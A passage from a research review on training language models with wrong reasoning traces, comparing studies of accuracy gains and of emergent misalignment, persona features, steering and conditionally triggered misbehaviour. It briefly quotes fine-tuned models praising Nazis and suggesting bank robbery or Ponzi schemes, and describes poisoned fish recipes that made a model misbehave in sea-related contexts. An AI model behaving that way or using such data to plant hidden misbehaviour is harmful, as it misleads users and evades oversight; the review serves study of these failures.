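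Some of the scores from before fine-tuning are also too low to reflect ability. Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would get about 10%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer in a form the scoring software could read. Much of the apparent gain from either kind of trace could therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

The results for wrong MMLU traces were less favorable. On general reasoning, all four Qwen students did worse after wrong MMLU traces than after correct ones, by between 2 and 5 points. Only Llama did better after the wrong traces, and its advantage came entirely from BBH. On MMLU-Pro, the loss from wrong traces grew with the size of the Qwen student, from 4 points for the 3B model to 7, 9 and 10 points for the larger ones. Larger students may have more correct knowledge for the wrong traces to interfere with, although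 four models are too few to establish a trend.

Training on wrong MMLU traces also gave a much smaller out-of-domain advantage over training on correct ones. The two smallest Qwen students and Llama scored 3 to 4 points higher in maths when trained on the wrong traces, but the 14B and 32B students did not. The large advantage in the first comparison was therefore specific to students trained on maths.

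A developer can combine both kinds of trace. When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of correct and wrong maths traces, it scored 52.7% in maths and 65.6% in general reasoning, each close to the better score from training on either kind alone. A mixture of correct and wrong MMLU traces gave 65.2% in general reasoning, slightly more than correct ones alone.

### Swapping ten thousand wrong traces

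Hou, Zhang and colleagues also studied mixtures in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They wanted to know why reinforcement learning often improves a model's reasoning outside the training subject more than SFT does. Reinforcement learning uses every attempt a model makes, right or wrong, whereas SFT usually gets one correct solution per problem. So they gave SFT as many traces as reinforcement learning had used. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the traces came from a copy of the same model already trained with reinforcement learning on maths.

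The full training set had 39,623 traces with correct answers and 98,641 with wrong ones (71%). Hou and colleagues measured general reasoning with twelve tests on subjects such as science, planning and flight booking. The student model averaged 33.8% before training and 43.7% after training on the full set, almost the same as the 43.8% from reinforcement learning. Training on only the traces with correct answers gave a somewhat lower score, even with three passes through them to make the amount of training similar.

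Then they replaced about 10,000 of the wrong traces with new correct ones from the same source. The average went from 43.7% to 43.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the swap made no detectable difference.

However, the swap was too small to be a strong test. It changed only about 7% of the training set and left 64% of the conclusions wrong. If replacing the whole set with correct traces added five points, and the benefit were proportional, replacing 7% would add less than 0.4 points, which this test could not have detected. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. The experiment is good evidence that a set of mostly wrong traces can be useful when it also contains many correct ones, but weak evidence that wrong and correct traces are equally valuable.

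Changing the teacher mattered far more. The student averaged only 36.7% when trained on traces from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. That was seven points lower than when it trained on the same numbers of correct and wrong traces from a retrained copy of itself.

### The results side by side

The table below leaves out the logic puzzles, whose wrong answers came without traces, and the experiment by Hou and colleagues, which had no students trained on wrong traces alone. The last column gives the share of the gain over the untrained score that remained when students were trained on wrong traces.

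| Study | Student | Training and test | Untrained | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 9% | 38% | 40% | 107% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 12% | 23% | 19% | 64% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | 0% | 36% | 16% | 44% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | MATH, deliberately flawed | 12% | 23% | 8% | −36% |
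| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 41.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 100% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU traces, general tests | 44.5% | 65.0% | 62.2% | 86% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths traces, general tests | 44.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 312% |

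Every set of wrong traces in the table had a 100% error rate by the answer check, yet the share kept ranged from −36% to 312%. A developer who knew only that all the conclusions were wrong could not have predicted whether training would help. Burns and colleagues had seen similar variation when they trained students on label sets with equal error rates but different kinds of error.

For students tested on the kind of problem they trained on, the share falls as the reasoning gets worse. It is highest for ordinary maths problems, where a capable teacher often makes one mistake in an otherwise sensible solution. It is lower for Countdown, where a wrong trace never completes the essential step, and negative when the teacher deliberately reasons badly. In these comparisons, wrong traces never beat correct ones by more than chance could explain.

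Wrong traces have a large advantage only in the last row, and that advantage depends on a correct-trace score that appears unusually low, based on Yu and colleagues' results.

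## Rival explanations of the gains from wrong traces

A wrong trace could help a student for several reasons, and each has different consequences for a developer whose overseer makes mistakes. If the student learns from the correct steps around the error, the overseer's reasoning has to be mostly sound for its traces to help. If the trace only brings out an ability the student already has, wrong traces won't help with tasks beyond that ability. Some of the gain may come from traces that reach the right answer, because the answer check can mistakenly reject them.

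### Most of the steps are right

One problem in Chandra and colleagues' data is to count the whole numbers between 100 and 200 that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 and by 8. In a wrong trace, a Qwen model works out that every such number is a multiple of 24 plus a remainder from 0 to 5, then counts four numbers for each of the six remainders and answers 24. The correct answer is 25, because the remainder 5 gives five numbers (101, 125, 149, 173 and 197), but a student could still learn the whole method from this trace.

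To see how typical such traces are, Chandra and colleagues read 10 wrong and 10 correct traces from each of two teachers. They judged that 13 of the 20 wrong traces had only minor problems, and that 14 of the 20 correct traces were correct throughout. If these proportions are typical, the two kinds of training set contain similar amounts of sound reasoning, and students should learn similar amounts from them. But with only 20 wrong traces sampled, the true share with only minor problems could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The researchers also graded whole traces, so they give no figure for the share of correct steps.

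Hou and colleagues' student did better when they added wrong traces to the correct ones, and they also suggest that correct intermediate steps may be the reason. Another explanation consistent with their data is that the extra traces add variety. They had Qwen3-32B label the solution methods in their traces and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and students trained on those sets used those methods more often on new questions. However, they counted a method as covered once it appeared 100 times, so a set with eight traces per problem will count as covering more methods than a set with one, even if the mixture of methods is the same.

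The useful part of a trace may also come well before its end. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the opening sections of long traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking as hints to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model that answers more briefly. The second model could solve problems with partial hints containing about 28% of a trace's sections and 12% of its tokens. If training works the same way, an error near the end of a trace does the student little harm.

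That assumption is doubtful, because a hint in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The hints' effects were also inconsistent, since on at least two thirds of the problems the model could succeed with one hint and fail with a longer one. Fan and colleagues think this happens because later sections can distract the model, but chance variation between its answers could produce the same pattern.

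The best evidence for this explanation is that wrong traces help less when less of their reasoning is sound, as happened on Countdown and with the deliberately flawed solutions.

### The wording is familiar

Chandra and colleagues put more weight on another explanation, which is that a student model learns more easily from text that resembles its own, and traces by a related model do so more than human solutions. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH problems, 0.57 on the teacher's correct traces and 0.58 on its wrong ones.

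In a test of this, the teacher paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no detail. Using the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy with the teacher's own correct traces was lower, at 34%.

But the paraphrases were hardly more familiar to the model than the originals. The researchers measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Paraphrasing lowered the perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873, a fall of about 0.03 in the loss. Human solutions and the teacher's correct traces differed by 0.29 in starting loss, about nine times as much, although the two figures come from different measurements.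 If familiarity explained the gains, the small change from paraphrasing would have to account for half of the smaller student's improvement over human solutions, and for more than all of the larger student's.

The paraphrases probably also changed how the final answer is presented. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the human solution ends with a sentence that gives a probability, while the paraphrase adds a separate line that begins "Final Answer". A student that learns to write such a line may score higher with answer-checking software without solving more problems.

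The programming results support the same explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 28% of the test tasks after training on human programs, 46% after training on paraphrased ones, 45% after training on wrong programs and 47% after training on correct ones. Since the paraphrased, wrong and correct programs gave almost the same score, most of the gain probably came from how the teacher presents a program.

Presentation also complicates Hou and colleagues' comparison of teachers, in which the student did better with traces from a retrained copy of itself than with traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B. When the student trained on one correct trace per problem, it scored 19.4% on MMLU-Pro with the copy's traces and 1.1% with Qwen3-14B's. The second score is far below chance, so the student must usually have failed to give an answer in a readable form.

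Familiarity does not explain which of a teacher's traces are useful. The deliberately flawed solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, which made them nearly as familiar to Gemma-2-2B as the correct traces, yet they lowered its accuracy. Gemma-2-2B's own traces should be the most familiar to it, but it did worse with 7,044 of its own wrong traces than with the larger teacher's wrong traces or with just 1,295 of its own correct ones. Familiar wording may help explain why model-written traces did better than human solutions, but not why wrong traces did nearly as well as correct ones.

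### The student can already solve such problems

Yu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on long traces mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. They call this form of elicitation the Behavioral Hypothesis. A wrong trace can demonstrate such reasoning just as well as a correct one.

They tested the idea by training students only on problems the students could already solve. They ran Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base eight times on each problem in a large collection and, for each model, kept the problems it solved at least seven times. This left 444 problems for the smaller model and 643 for the larger. They then sampled many traces for each problem to make the training sets about as large as one built from 3,000 random problems. The students improved about as much with the easy problems as with the random ones.

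The students already knew the answers to these problems, so they can't have improved by learning them. They could still have learned a method or a habit from the traces, such as checking a result before moving on. The experiment supports elicitation as an account of fine-tuning in general, but all its traces were correct, so it is evidence about wrong traces only if they work the same way.

A second experiment by Yu and colleagues fits the same account. They built one training set by sampling 128 traces for each of 500 problems and another by sampling four traces for each of 16,000 problems, keeping only the correct traces in both. Students trained on either set did about equally well, so they didn't need to see a wide range of problems.

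Prompting offers another way to measure elicitation, because solved examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers without any training. In Chandra and colleagues' results for Gemma and Llama on MATH and GSM8K, four solved examples in the prompt produced between 45% and 67% of the gain from training on correct traces, while training on wrong traces produced at least 64%. On Countdown, the four examples produced between 17% and 42% of the gain, depending on the student, and training on wrong traces produced between 44% and 55%. Wrong traces therefore worked best on the tasks where prompting also worked best, as we would expect if the gains came from elicitation. They also did somewhat better than prompting in every case, so training gave the students something that four examples couldn't.

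### Wrong traces come from harder problems

Correct and wrong traces also tend to come from different problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a teacher attempts each one 16 times, solving each easy problem 14 times and each hard problem twice. Seven eighths of its correct traces then come from easy problems, compared with one eighth of its wrong traces. Yu and colleagues collected their traces this way and did not match the correct and wrong sets problem by problem. If students learn more from hard problems, this difference could hide some of the harm from the wrong answers.

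Chandra and colleagues' training sets allow a rough check, because the correct and wrong sets overlap to different degrees. The sizes of the two MATH sets imply that at least about 4,400 of the 7,500 problems had both a correct and a wrong trace. In programming, 250 of the 354 tasks in the correct set were also in the wrong set. With this much overlap, correct solutions usually did better, by 4 points for Gemma-2-2B on MATH and by 2 to 6 points for the three students in programming. The wrong traces did as well as the correct ones on GSM8K, where they probably dealt with harder problems.

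Selection would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The programming test had only 200 tasks, and Llama's best score on MATH was slightly higher with wrong traces despite the overlap. The experiment with solvable problems also counts against selection, since student models learned about as much from easy problems as from a random mixture.

Harder problems may still matter because of the style of reasoning they produce. Tian and colleagues found that a student trained on wrong maths traces used words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often than one trained on correct traces, and wrote fewer digits. In one example, a problem about two dog walkers asks for a value of $x$ that isn't zero. The student trained on correct traces answered 0, while the other first got 3, noticed that this didn't work, and eventually reached the right answer, 5. A teacher probably hesitates and checks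 more on hard problems, whether or not it solves them, so a student could pick up this habit from correct traces on hard problems.

Traces about hard problems are probably longer too, and models sometimes learn more from longer traces. Yu and colleagues' student models did better with traces that averaged about 9,000 tokens than with traces of about 1,300, at least under the standard loss. But the long traces came from the teacher's thinking mode, so they differed in more than length.

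Fan and colleagues got mixed results when they compared training on 1,000 traces that they had cut to the shortest useful length with training on 1,000 full traces from s1, a published collection. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 51.6% in maths before training, 57.2% after training on the full traces and 50.9% after training on the shortened ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 59.3% to 51.4% after the full traces, but only to 56.4% after the shortened ones. The shortened traces came from the model being trained and the full ones did not, so the source of the traces, as well as their length, could explain the differences. Three of the five test sets also had only 30 problems each.

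### Some "wrong" answers may be right

A trace can fail the answer check because the reference answer is wrong, or because the software fails to recognise a correct answer. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort their wrong traces by type of error, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong maths traces (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System". Their prompt divides this category into "Incorrect Ground Truth" and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", and in both cases the trace's answer would be right.

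Taken literally, then, only 29% of the "wrong" maths traces had a wrong answer, though the true share is probably higher. The prompt required Gemini to choose one error category and gave it no way to report that it had found no error. If Gemini missed a subtle mistake, it would naturally have put the trace in the evaluation category. Some of the traces are certainly wrong. In one, a graph of the distance a driver has covered has every second gridline labelled, at 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles. The trace counts each gridline as 40 miles instead of 20, and so gets an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32.

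Faulty checking would explain much of what Tian and colleagues found on familiar subjects. If most of the maths traces marked wrong were actually right, students trained on them should do about as well in maths as students trained on correct traces, and they did. Gemini assigned only 23% of the MMLU traces marked wrong to the evaluation category, and students trained on the MMLU traces marked wrong usually did worse on general reasoning than students trained on correct ones.

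Faulty checking can't explain why students trained on wrong maths traces did so much better than the others on general reasoning, because a correct trace mislabelled as wrong should be no better than any other correct trace. Tian and colleagues credit the variety of errors in wrong traces, but their counts don't support this. Most of the maths traces fell into the one category that isn't a reasoning error. The MMLU traces contained far more logical errors and misunderstandings, yet they gave a much smaller advantage outside their subject.

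They also argue that wrong traces reduce overfitting, in which a student fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on other tasks. Trained on correct maths traces, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% on MMLU-Pro after five passes through the data and 33% after twenty. Trained on wrong traces, it scored 44% and then 54%. If the student was increasingly overfitting to the correct traces, its score should have fallen between the fifth and twentieth passes, but it rose. Overfitting could have done the damage before the fifth pass, but a persistent problem with the form of the student's answers would produce the same low scores.

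The fault seems to be much less common in other studies. Chandra and colleagues read 20 wrong traces and found a mistake in every one, so it is unlikely that more than about 14% of the traces they counted as wrong were actually right. Students still kept about half of the gain on Countdown, where a program can check whether an expression reaches the target without using a reference answer that might be wrong.

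### The trace need not mean what it says

The most radical explanation is that the content of a trace hardly matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30-cell mazes. Each trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it examined, their distances from the start and their estimated distances to the goal. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. These models did about as well as models trained on the right traces, and better on kinds of maze that were absent from training.

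Puduppully and colleagues did a similar experiment with their computer-generated word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee, and the model has to calculate the number of organs in the marsh. Models trained on traces from other problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. Every trace these models wrote was invalid because it contained quantities from another problem.

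But the irrelevant traces didn't produce this result. Models that trained on answers alone, with no traces, did slightly better.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 82% came mostly from short problems. With irrelevant traces, the model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. On the deepest problems it did little better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. Choosing irrelevant traces with the same number of operations as the problem made no difference. Evidently, the models could solve short problems without using the trace but needed a relevant one for long problems.

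The two studies may have reached different results because they made their tests harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes were the same size as those in training but had a different layout, with loops and open caves. The harder word problems needed more operations than any in training, so a model had more intermediate results to track. A relevant trace gives it a place to write them down.

Neither study used pretrained students or wrong traces written by a capable teacher, which are at least about the right problem. Content clearly matters for pretrained students. When Li and colleagues trained a student on traces in which every step came from another problem, its accuracy fell below what it had been before that training. The weaker claim that a student can benefit from a trace without learning to write valid ones still stands.

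### An experiment that would separate them

The sound-steps and elicitation explanations fit the results best. They are hard to tell apart because most experiments used tasks the student could already partly do and traces with mostly sound steps. Familiar wording and faulty checking each explain part of the results in some studies, and no study has properly tested selection.

A better experiment would begin with problems that the same teacher solves only some of the time. The researchers would check each answer independently and pair every wrong trace with a correct one of similar length for the same problem. This would rule out selection and faulty checking as explanations, and the two sets would be about equally familiar to the student. Any remaining difference between training on the two sets would show how much the errors hurt the student's performance.

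The researchers would then mark the first error in each wrong trace and make two altered versions of the wrong set. One version would leave the error and everything after it out of the loss. The other would replace the sound steps before the error with unsound ones in the same style. Each set would need the same small number of complete, correct solutions, so that every student learned how to finish an answer. If the gain comes from the sound steps, the first version should keep most of it and the second should lose it. If the student only needs examples of how to set out its reasoning, both versions should keep most of the gain.

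A test of the elicitation explanation would have to include tasks that the student almost never solves before training, even with examples in its prompt and many attempts. If training only elicits abilities the student already has, no set of traces should help much on those tasks. If wrong traces with sound steps did help, the student would have learned something new from them.

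## What the model infers about whoever wrote the demonstrations

Chelsea's trace suggests a competent writer who got careless, and the lemonade trace suggests a joker or a saboteur. If fine-tuning makes the student more like whoever would have written its demonstrations, wrong answers could change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the errors.

Marks and colleagues describe this as a weighting of hypotheses. Pretraining gives a model many possible characters for the assistant it will play, some more probable than others. Each training example then raises the weight of the characters who would be likely to give that response and lowers the weight of the rest. For a kind of author $h$ and demonstrations with prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$,

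$$P(h \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of that kind of author before training. The product is the likelihood, the probability that such an author would give these responses.

Suppose three kinds of author could have written the answers to a set of short questions. A careless author knows the subject but is wrong 10% of the time, an ignorant author is wrong 60% of the time, and a bad adviser, who wants to mislead, is wrong 95% of the time. The table shows how the probability of each kind of author changes with the answers.

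| Author | Prior | 5 answers, 1 wrong | 5 answers, all wrong | 10 answers, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 98% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Ignorant | 9% | 2% | 47% | 8% |
| Bad adviser | 1% | under 0.1% | 52% | 92% |

One wrong answer among five makes the careless author even more probable. Ten wrong answers in a row make the bad adviser the most probable author, despite a prior of only 1%.

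The outcome also depends on whether the model treats each conclusion or each step as a piece of evidence. Suppose it sees five traces of 50 steps, each with one slip that makes the conclusion wrong. All five conclusions are wrong, which points to the bad adviser. But only five of the 250 steps are wrong, which would mean the author is almost certainly careless.

Nobody has established that this model of fine-tuning is right. Training adjusts parameters to lower a loss and doesn't calculate these probabilities explicitly. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely such characters explain what AI assistants do.

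### Wrong answers in eight subjects

The idea attracted attention because of a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers.

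Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that ordinary wrong answers can have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

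Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones. This fits the idea that the model infers what kind of person wrote the answers, since an expert who hides an error in technical detail seems more sinister than one who tells people never to see a doctor. But the scoring may explain part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues classed absurd or satirical responses as incoherent and resampled them, and the models trained on obvious errors gave more of these.

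Wang and colleagues also found misalignment without imitation when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This happened even though a reward is a single number, which contains much less information about an author than a written answer does. The reasoning of some of these models included references to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

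### Looking for the author inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, and tested whether each one could change the model's behaviour.

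In a test called steering, Wang and colleagues add a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes, or subtract it. Adding the strongest feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, although it had never been trained on the wrong answers. Subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

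Researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the ones who would give such answers. Those characters have other habits, which then appear outside the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong answers activated a feature for understatement. This is roughly what we would expect if the model distinguishes someone who is joking from someone who gives bad advice less openly.

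Steering shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but fine-tuning could also produce it through other changes. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a persona direction from a 32-billion-parameter model lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, so nearly half remained.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models and again found features for sarcasm, deception and characters that people use to get around safety rules. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content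 did. The author account can explain this, because a villainous answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence about the assistant's own character than a story about a villain.

### Disputes over the persona account

The strongest criticism comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's response tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona.

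The format of the demonstrations also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut it by about half on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for datasets in the same format but not across formats. In one case, removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

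These results are evidence against the idea that the model adopts a single evil character in every context. They are weaker evidence against the view of Marks and colleagues, who say that training produces a range of assistant characters and that the context of a conversation selects among them. On that view, bad medical advice is better evidence of how its author would answer another request for advice than of how they would translate a sentence. But this view is also harder to refute, because it is so flexible.

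A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post similarly argued that the persona account would have explained the result equally well if models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, since most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. By his estimate, about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file for no apparent reason, and the few lines the model adds always contain a vulnerability.

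Both arguments depend on how often an ignorant author would make the same errors. If the ignorant author in the table were also wrong 95% of the time, they would still be nine times as probable as the bad adviser after ten wrong answers. The commenter was right that the account needs predictions made in advance, and making them would require an estimate of that error rate.

Training data can cause misalignment without containing errors. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned a model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music. About 5.9% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. The model may infer that a provocative or sarcastic person wrote the data, or any odd training data may weaken the assistant's usual character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent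 Misalignment* (2026) supports a version of the second explanation, with evidence that harmful data reduce a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

The resulting models also don't always have a consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A harmful model might describe itself as aligned because it has taken on a character who lies, or because its self-description no longer depends on its behaviour.

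It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the training task. Yet Li, Dai and colleagues observed it in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that reported rates depend on the dataset, the training set-up, the judge and the scoring thresholds.

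### Where the weighting fails

The formula makes two testable predictions. The first is that the prior should hardly matter after thousands of wrong answers. In the table, if the bad adviser were ten times less probable at the start, only about five more wrong answers would make up the difference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that had seen different portrayals of AI in pretraining, including one with extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. This result matches the prediction, but most theories would probably have allowed for it too.

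The second prediction fails. The formula multiplies the evidence from all the demonstrations, so their order shouldn't matter, and a bad adviser should still be overwhelmingly probable after 6,000 bad answers and then 120 good ones. But after a model had trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on 120 pieces of secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared. Recent examples evidently count for more than earlier ones.

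This recovery may be less complete than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples quickly restored a model's behaviour, but traced much of the effect to a difference in response length. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found traces of the bad behaviour even after 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model was misaligned about 0.04% of the time on standard questions, and 0.41% of the time when asked to answer as a piece of Python text, a format that resembled the insecure-code data.

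### Why wrong maths can help while wrong advice corrupts

In earlier experiments, training on wrong maths traces often made students more accurate, whereas Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers made students behave harmfully. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things, and the same training run could make a student better at arithmetic and worse at giving advice. The subject can't fully explain the difference, since maths was one of the eight subjects in which wrong answers did harm.

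A more important difference may be whether the errors were honest. The teachers in most of the wrong-trace studies were trying to solve the problems, while GPT-4o wrote its wrong answers on request. Wang and colleagues tested honest errors by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 5,039 low-quality human answers to maths questions. After they excluded incoherent models, misalignment was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

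That comparison is weaker than it seems, because training on human answers, good or bad, made the models incoherent within five to ten steps. Those that passed the filter may have had little time to learn from the errors. The human answers also differed from GPT-4o's in style and in the kinds of errors they contained. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human errors could cause true emergent misalignment.

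A fairer test would use one teacher for both honest and deliberate errors. Chandra and colleagues did this with Gemma when they measured accuracy. Accuracy rose after training on Gemma's honest failures and fell after training on flawed solutions it wrote on request, but the requested solutions also contained far less reasoning that was sound. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which argues that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment, controls the style more closely. For GSM8K problems, it uses nearly the same instructions to produce correct and deliberately wrong solutions. Both must be short, contain no hedging and end with a number, but a deliberately wrong solution counts as a failure if it reaches the true answer.

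The phrase "their own beliefs" points to a problem for weak overseers. A mistake looks honest only to a reader who thinks the author didn't know better. If a strong student can already give the right answer, and is trained on the demonstrations as if an equally knowledgeable assistant had written them, it could treat the overseer's mistakes as lies. If so, honest errors could become more harmful as students become more capable than their overseers. This extrapolates from the author account, and the experiments on human answers don't support it so far.

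Written reasoning may also protect a student, because it gives evidence of competence that a bare answer lacks. In Chelsea's trace, the sensible plan and correct early steps make sabotage an unlikely explanation. Most of the wrong advice in these experiments included no such reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and found that including the teacher's reasoning reduced, but didn't eliminate, the misalignment that certain prompts could bring out. Because those answers were lies, the experiment doesn't test how much the reasoning behind an honest mistake would help.

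### Mixed and uniform errors

When only a few answers are wrong, the model should be more likely to infer that their author was careless. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, before the model's behaviour changed.

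Good examples may hide misalignment if they look different from the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% with up to 90% insecure code in the training data. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The model had learned to behave badly mostly in contexts that resembled the insecure code.

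Their other experiment is closer to the case of an overseer with a blind spot. They trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes included a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. When 20% of the recipes contained fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The same complaint about a road trip produced no misaligned answers.

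A student can recognise and predict the error in this training set, as it can with the overseer who trusts ringed mushrooms. But the student learned more than the error, since its bad behaviour spread from recipes to other conversations about the sea. These recipes were deliberately poisonous, so the result doesn't show whether an overseer's sincere mistakes about fish would spread in the same way. The author account suggests that they would spread less.

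### False examples in a prompt

A model can also draw conclusions from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that giving the examples random labels barely lowered accuracy on many classification tasks. The examples still showed what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to format an answer. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi et al., 2023) tested examples with consistently wrong labels. Partway through its layers, the model's provisional answers were about as accurate as with correct examples, but accuracy fell in later layers, where some components copied the wrong labels from the prompt.

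Such a model seems to have worked out the truth and then followed its examples, much as Du and colleagues' model still did addition internally despite its memorised errors. Marks and colleagues offer a similar explanation for prompts with many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. The examples are strong evidence that this assistant obeys everything, so the model continues in that character.

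Prompting and fine-tuning aren't interchangeable, though, since in Li, Dai and colleagues' comparison, closeness to the training data mattered only after fine-tuning.

### Telling the model that the error was requested

If misalignment comes from what the model infers about the author of an error, a developer could change that inference without removing the error. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. Betley and colleagues had already found some evidence for this idea. Training on the same insecure code didn't produce broad misalignment when the user in the training data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

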